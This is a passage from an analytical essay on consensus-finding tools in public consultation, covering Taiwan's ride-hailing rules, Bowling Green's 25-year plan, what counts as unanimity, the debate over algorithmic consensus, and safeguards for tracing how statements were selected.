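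That slate can affect who stays. Suppose the mediator in the twelve-person example opens a second round with a1, a2 and a3, and participants 7 to 12 leave because they approve none of these opinions. The six who remain approve all three. The unrepresented share falls from 50% to zero although the slate hasn't changed, and a report on the second round alone would show complete agreement. The mediator can detect this by comparing the return rates of people who approved something on the first slate and people who approved nothing.

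### Taiwan's rules for ride-hailing

The Uber discussion was part of vTaiwan, a consultation process that the Computational Democracy Project describes as bringing citizens and government together online and in person. The organisers had told participants they would ask the transport ministry to respond before deciding whether to continue.

The ministry sent an official, Wang Mu-heng, to a meeting on 27 August 2015 that Uber and one of its critics also attended. Wang said he had come to listen as well as to give the official position, according to the transcript on archive.tw (2015).

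Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* reports that in May 2016 the government agreed to ratify the points of consensus. Tang lists two. The first was that private cars dispatched through an app should be legal and shouldn't have to be yellow, but only yellow taxis could pick people up on the street. The second was that the government should support similar platforms run by cooperatives in underserved areas, though the group didn't agree on whether to use research subsidies or tax incentives.

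The rules included some of the consensus. From July 2016, taxis would no longer have to be yellow, and "high-end" services could operate through apps as long as they didn't charge less than existing taxis. Tang's summary of the consensus doesn't include the price condition.

The proposal to legalise private cars did much worse. According to a December 2016 opinion article in the Taipei Times, the government's "diverse taxi" plan still relied on special commercial vehicles and drivers, so it couldn't fully replace ride-sharing. That month the legislature sharply raised the fines for unlicensed ride services (Fortune, *Why Uber Is Disappointed by This New Restriction in Taiwan*, 2016). Uber suspended its service in February 2017 and returned two months later, working with licensed rental companies.

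The consultation therefore seems to have helped the government modernise taxis, but the ministry and the legislature decided whether ordinary drivers could carry passengers for money. Their decision went against part of a consensus that the government had agreed to ratify. Even without the consultation, the ministry might have relaxed the taxi rules to help taxis compete with Uber.

### Bowling Green's 25-year plan

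The discussion in Bowling Green ran from 14 February to 17 March 2025. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas* reports that for more than half of the 3,940 statements, at least 80% of the people who voted on the statement agreed with it. The Financial Times' *How bots could help revive democracy* describes how Doug Gorman, the elected head of the county government, chose to start with these shared priorities and leave more divisive ideas until later.

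But about 2,000 statements had passed the 80% agreement mark. Participants could approve as many as they liked without considering the cost, so someone still had to choose which ones went into the plan.

Eight groups of volunteers made much of that choice. According to Warren County, they reviewed the public's statements and combined them with their own ideas. A local firm and a steering committee then merged the groups' recommendations into nine priorities, which they presented to the county's governing body on 30 April 2026.

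Several popular ideas are in the final plan. StateScoop's *Kentucky city wraps AI project collecting community planning feedback* lists the first three in the table as near-unanimous. Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News that the fourth had over 80% support (*What Could BG Be?*, 2025).

| Popular idea in 2025 | Related proposal in the 2026 plan |
|---|---|
| More medical specialists, so that residents needn't travel to Nashville | Recruit specialists in the fields with the greatest need, such as obstetrics and mental health |
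| Preserve historic buildings | Protect historic areas through zoning and help to pay for restoration |
| Use existing retail space before building more | List vacant buildings and land for investors to convert |
| Redevelop the riverfront | Build restaurants, music venues and recreational spaces by the river |

These matches don't prove that the votes affected the outcome. Work on riverfront parks and whitewater activities was already under way, for example, and local leaders had been discussing the area's future since 2023. The votes had a clearer effect on funding, since Apolitical reports that the county used the riverfront result when asking the federal government for money.

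Residents also wrote about crime, policing and fire services, but none of the nine priorities concerns them. This is probably because none of the eight volunteer groups was responsible for public safety. The groups had formed before the public discussion to cover subjects such as housing, tourism and public health. Officials may be dealing with policing elsewhere, but the organisers' list of groups still determined which statements had someone to argue for them.

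Two divisive ideas, recreational marijuana and more options for private education, are also missing from the nine priorities. Fast Feed's *A small US city experiments with AI*, a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, mentions both. The county's preference for agreement may be one reason, but the county also has no power to legalise marijuana, which is a matter for the state.

### How unanimous is unanimous?

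The Bowling Green Daily News lists five statements that nobody opposed, including one on improving Old Louisville Road and one on affordable housing for young people. Each of the five received between 28 and 58 agree votes, while the average statement received about 263 votes of all kinds.

A statement is more likely to get unanimous votes when few people vote on it. If 90% of residents support a statement, there is about a 5% chance that 28 randomly chosen voters will all agree with it. The chance that 263 will is close to zero. With thousands of statements, some will look unanimous by luck, and a list of unanimous statements will consist mostly of those with few votes. The five statements are probably popular, but the votes don't show that they are more popular than one with 240 agree votes and 20 disagree votes.

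A slate can lack broad support even when each statement in it has broad support. Suppose five people vote on five statements and each person rejects a different one. Every statement then has 80% support, but nobody approves all five. An organiser who presents this slate as what the community wants is attributing to it a set of views that no participant holds in full. Reporting how many people approve all or most of the slate would prevent this mistake.

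### The dispute over consensus

Supporters of consensus make a practical argument. Sam Ford, whose firm helped run the Bowling Green project, asked StateScoop why people are so quick to look for disagreements when there is so much work to do on things they agree on. Gorman told PBS that an ordinary town hall meeting might attract 23 people, 20 of them unhappy. A county government can't do everything at once, and it can start with the riverfront and still take up school choice later.

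The opposing view draws heavily on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who regards conflict between legitimate opponents as a permanent part of democracy. Crawford (2016) applies this idea to software in *Can an Algorithm Be Agonistic?*, arguing that sites such as YouTube and Facebook host incompatible views but use algorithms that produce clear winners, often without showing how those winners are chosen. Hafid and colleagues cite Crawford when they point out that it is difficult to decide which opinions deserve selection where incompatible perspectives coexist.

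Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, says Polis creates "illusions of consensus". People normally reach a consensus by talking, but Connor argues that Polis's developers treat it as a pattern already present in the votes, which software only has to find. She quotes Rogier de la Rive Box, who leads a Dutch civic association and stopped using Polis after one experiment. He found "no substantive connections" between the statements the software presented as consensus, and thought a real consensus required people to discuss the question in person.

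Connor relies mainly on press coverage and the developers' public remarks, and she found no other public criticism like de la Rive Box's. This is too little evidence to say how often organisers are misled, but the example of the five voters shows that the problem is real. "Widely supported statements" would be a more accurate label than "consensus".

Revel and Pénigaud take a position between the two. They think software could reveal common ground that party loyalties hide, and that this could help people act together. They object to treating the result as the will of the people, because it partly depends on which rule is chosen. They compare such results to a compass, which helps people find their way but doesn't choose the destination. They also warn that leaders could use the results to justify plans they already had.

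### What deliberation can achieve without consensus

Dryzek and List offer a way past part of this dispute in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003). They start from a well-known problem with majority voting. Suppose three people rank three policies for a new taxi service:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban | Regulate | Permit freely |
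| 2 | Regulate | Permit freely | Ban |
| 3 | Permit freely | Ban | Regulate |

Two of the three prefer a ban to regulation, two prefer regulation to free entry, and two prefer free entry to a ban. Whichever policy they choose, a majority would rather have another.

Discussion can solve this without changing anyone's first choice. If all three come to see the policies as a scale from strict to lenient, person 3, who wants the most lenient policy, will rank a ban last. Regulation then beats each of the other policies by two votes to one. The three still disagree about which policy is best, but majority voting gives a stable answer because they all see the policies on the same scale.

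Dryzek and List add that discussion can reveal new options, and that people find it harder to misstate their preferences when they have to defend them to others. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) provides some evidence for the main claim. Participants' rankings tended to fit a common scale better after deliberative polls than before, and the effect was larger on topics that had received less public attention.

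Those participants learned about the subject and talked to one another, though. Polis users can't reply to anyone or give reasons for their votes, so the same benefits may not follow. Counting approvals can't produce a circle like the one above, but the officials who receive the slate often have to choose between competing policies. A slate made up only of shared statements leaves out the main disagreement and where people stand on it, which would help them choose.

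### Seeing and tracing the selection

For a selection to be legitimate, participants should be able to understand and challenge it. Revel and Pénigaud argue that people can't give informed consent to a process they don't understand. A language model also can't take responsibility for its summary, so a person has to.

Beth Simone Noveck argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that AI-assisted summaries of public input should be faithful to what people said and preserve their disagreements. She also argues that people should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and contest it, and that there should be a clear link between what the government hears and what it decides.

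Bowling Green meets this standard only in part. Lukensmeyer writes that residents could trace their ideas into the final vision, and the table of popular ideas suggests they could do so by subject. But the plan's list of priorities doesn't include vote figures, so a reader can't tell which priorities came from the public and which from the volunteers. Lukensmeyer also asks how the community will hold its leaders to the result. The plan's ninth priority partly addresses this by calling for five-year cycles with measurable targets and further public feedback.

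Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that 83% of the residents surveyed expected a better plan because of the AI-generated report. This suggests that they were satisfied, but the figure comes from the software's supplier and measures residents' hopes before the plan existed, so it is weak evidence of whether the selection was fair.

### Do the safeguards work?

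Publishing the selection rule and the votes helps researchers. For example, the online copy of the Taiwanese discussion lets readers apply several selection rules to the same statements and compare the results. Whether publishing them helps ordinary participants is less clear. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec tested three levels of explanation on 103 students whose classmates had graded their work online. Students who got lower grades than they expected trusted the process less, unless they received an explanation of how it worked. Adding the raw scores to the explanation cancelled this benefit. A short explanation for everyone, with the data available separately, therefore seems better than publishing the data alone.

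Linking each selected statement to data on its support takes little effort and is useful. Without the counts that the newspaper printed, its readers could not have seen that the "unanimous" statements had few votes. A complete entry would show how many people agreed, disagreed and passed, and how much support the statement had in each opinion group.

A list of what the slate leaves out is just as important, but with thousands of statements it needs a sensible order. The mediator could rank omitted statements by how many of their supporters approve nothing on the slate. If the slate in the twelve-person example is a1, a2 and b1, the list looks like this:

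| Omitted statement | Supporters | Supporters who approve nothing on the slate |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | 2 | 2 |
| x | 4 | 1 |
| a3 | 6 | 0 |

Ranking by total support would put c1 last, although its supporters have the best reason to complain. The last column also shows whether the slate satisfies JR, which it does because every figure is below four. No experiment has yet shown that readers use such a list, but the mediator can produce it from the votes in seconds.

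Participants can also review a draft before it goes to officials, as the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders did when they voted on the rewritten statements. Connor describes an experiment by the developers of Polis, who worried that a language model's summaries might be wrong. They had the model turn the summaries into new statements that were likely to win agreement, with the idea that participants could vote on them. But people can agree with every statement in a draft that omits their main concern. In a better review, the organiser would also ask participants what is missing and publish a reply to each objection that several people raise.

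The most demanding check is a public vote. In Fort Collins, Colorado, 20 residents chosen by lottery spent 30 hours discussing what to do with the site of a demolished stadium, and recommended a mixture of uses. Opponents collected enough signatures to put their own single-use plan on the ballot. The city council added the residents' recommendation to the same ballot, and Lukensmeyer reports that voters backed it. The vote gave people who had taken no part in the discussion a chance to reject its result. But a public vote is too expensive for most consultations, and voters can't choose a proposal that was dropped before the ballot.
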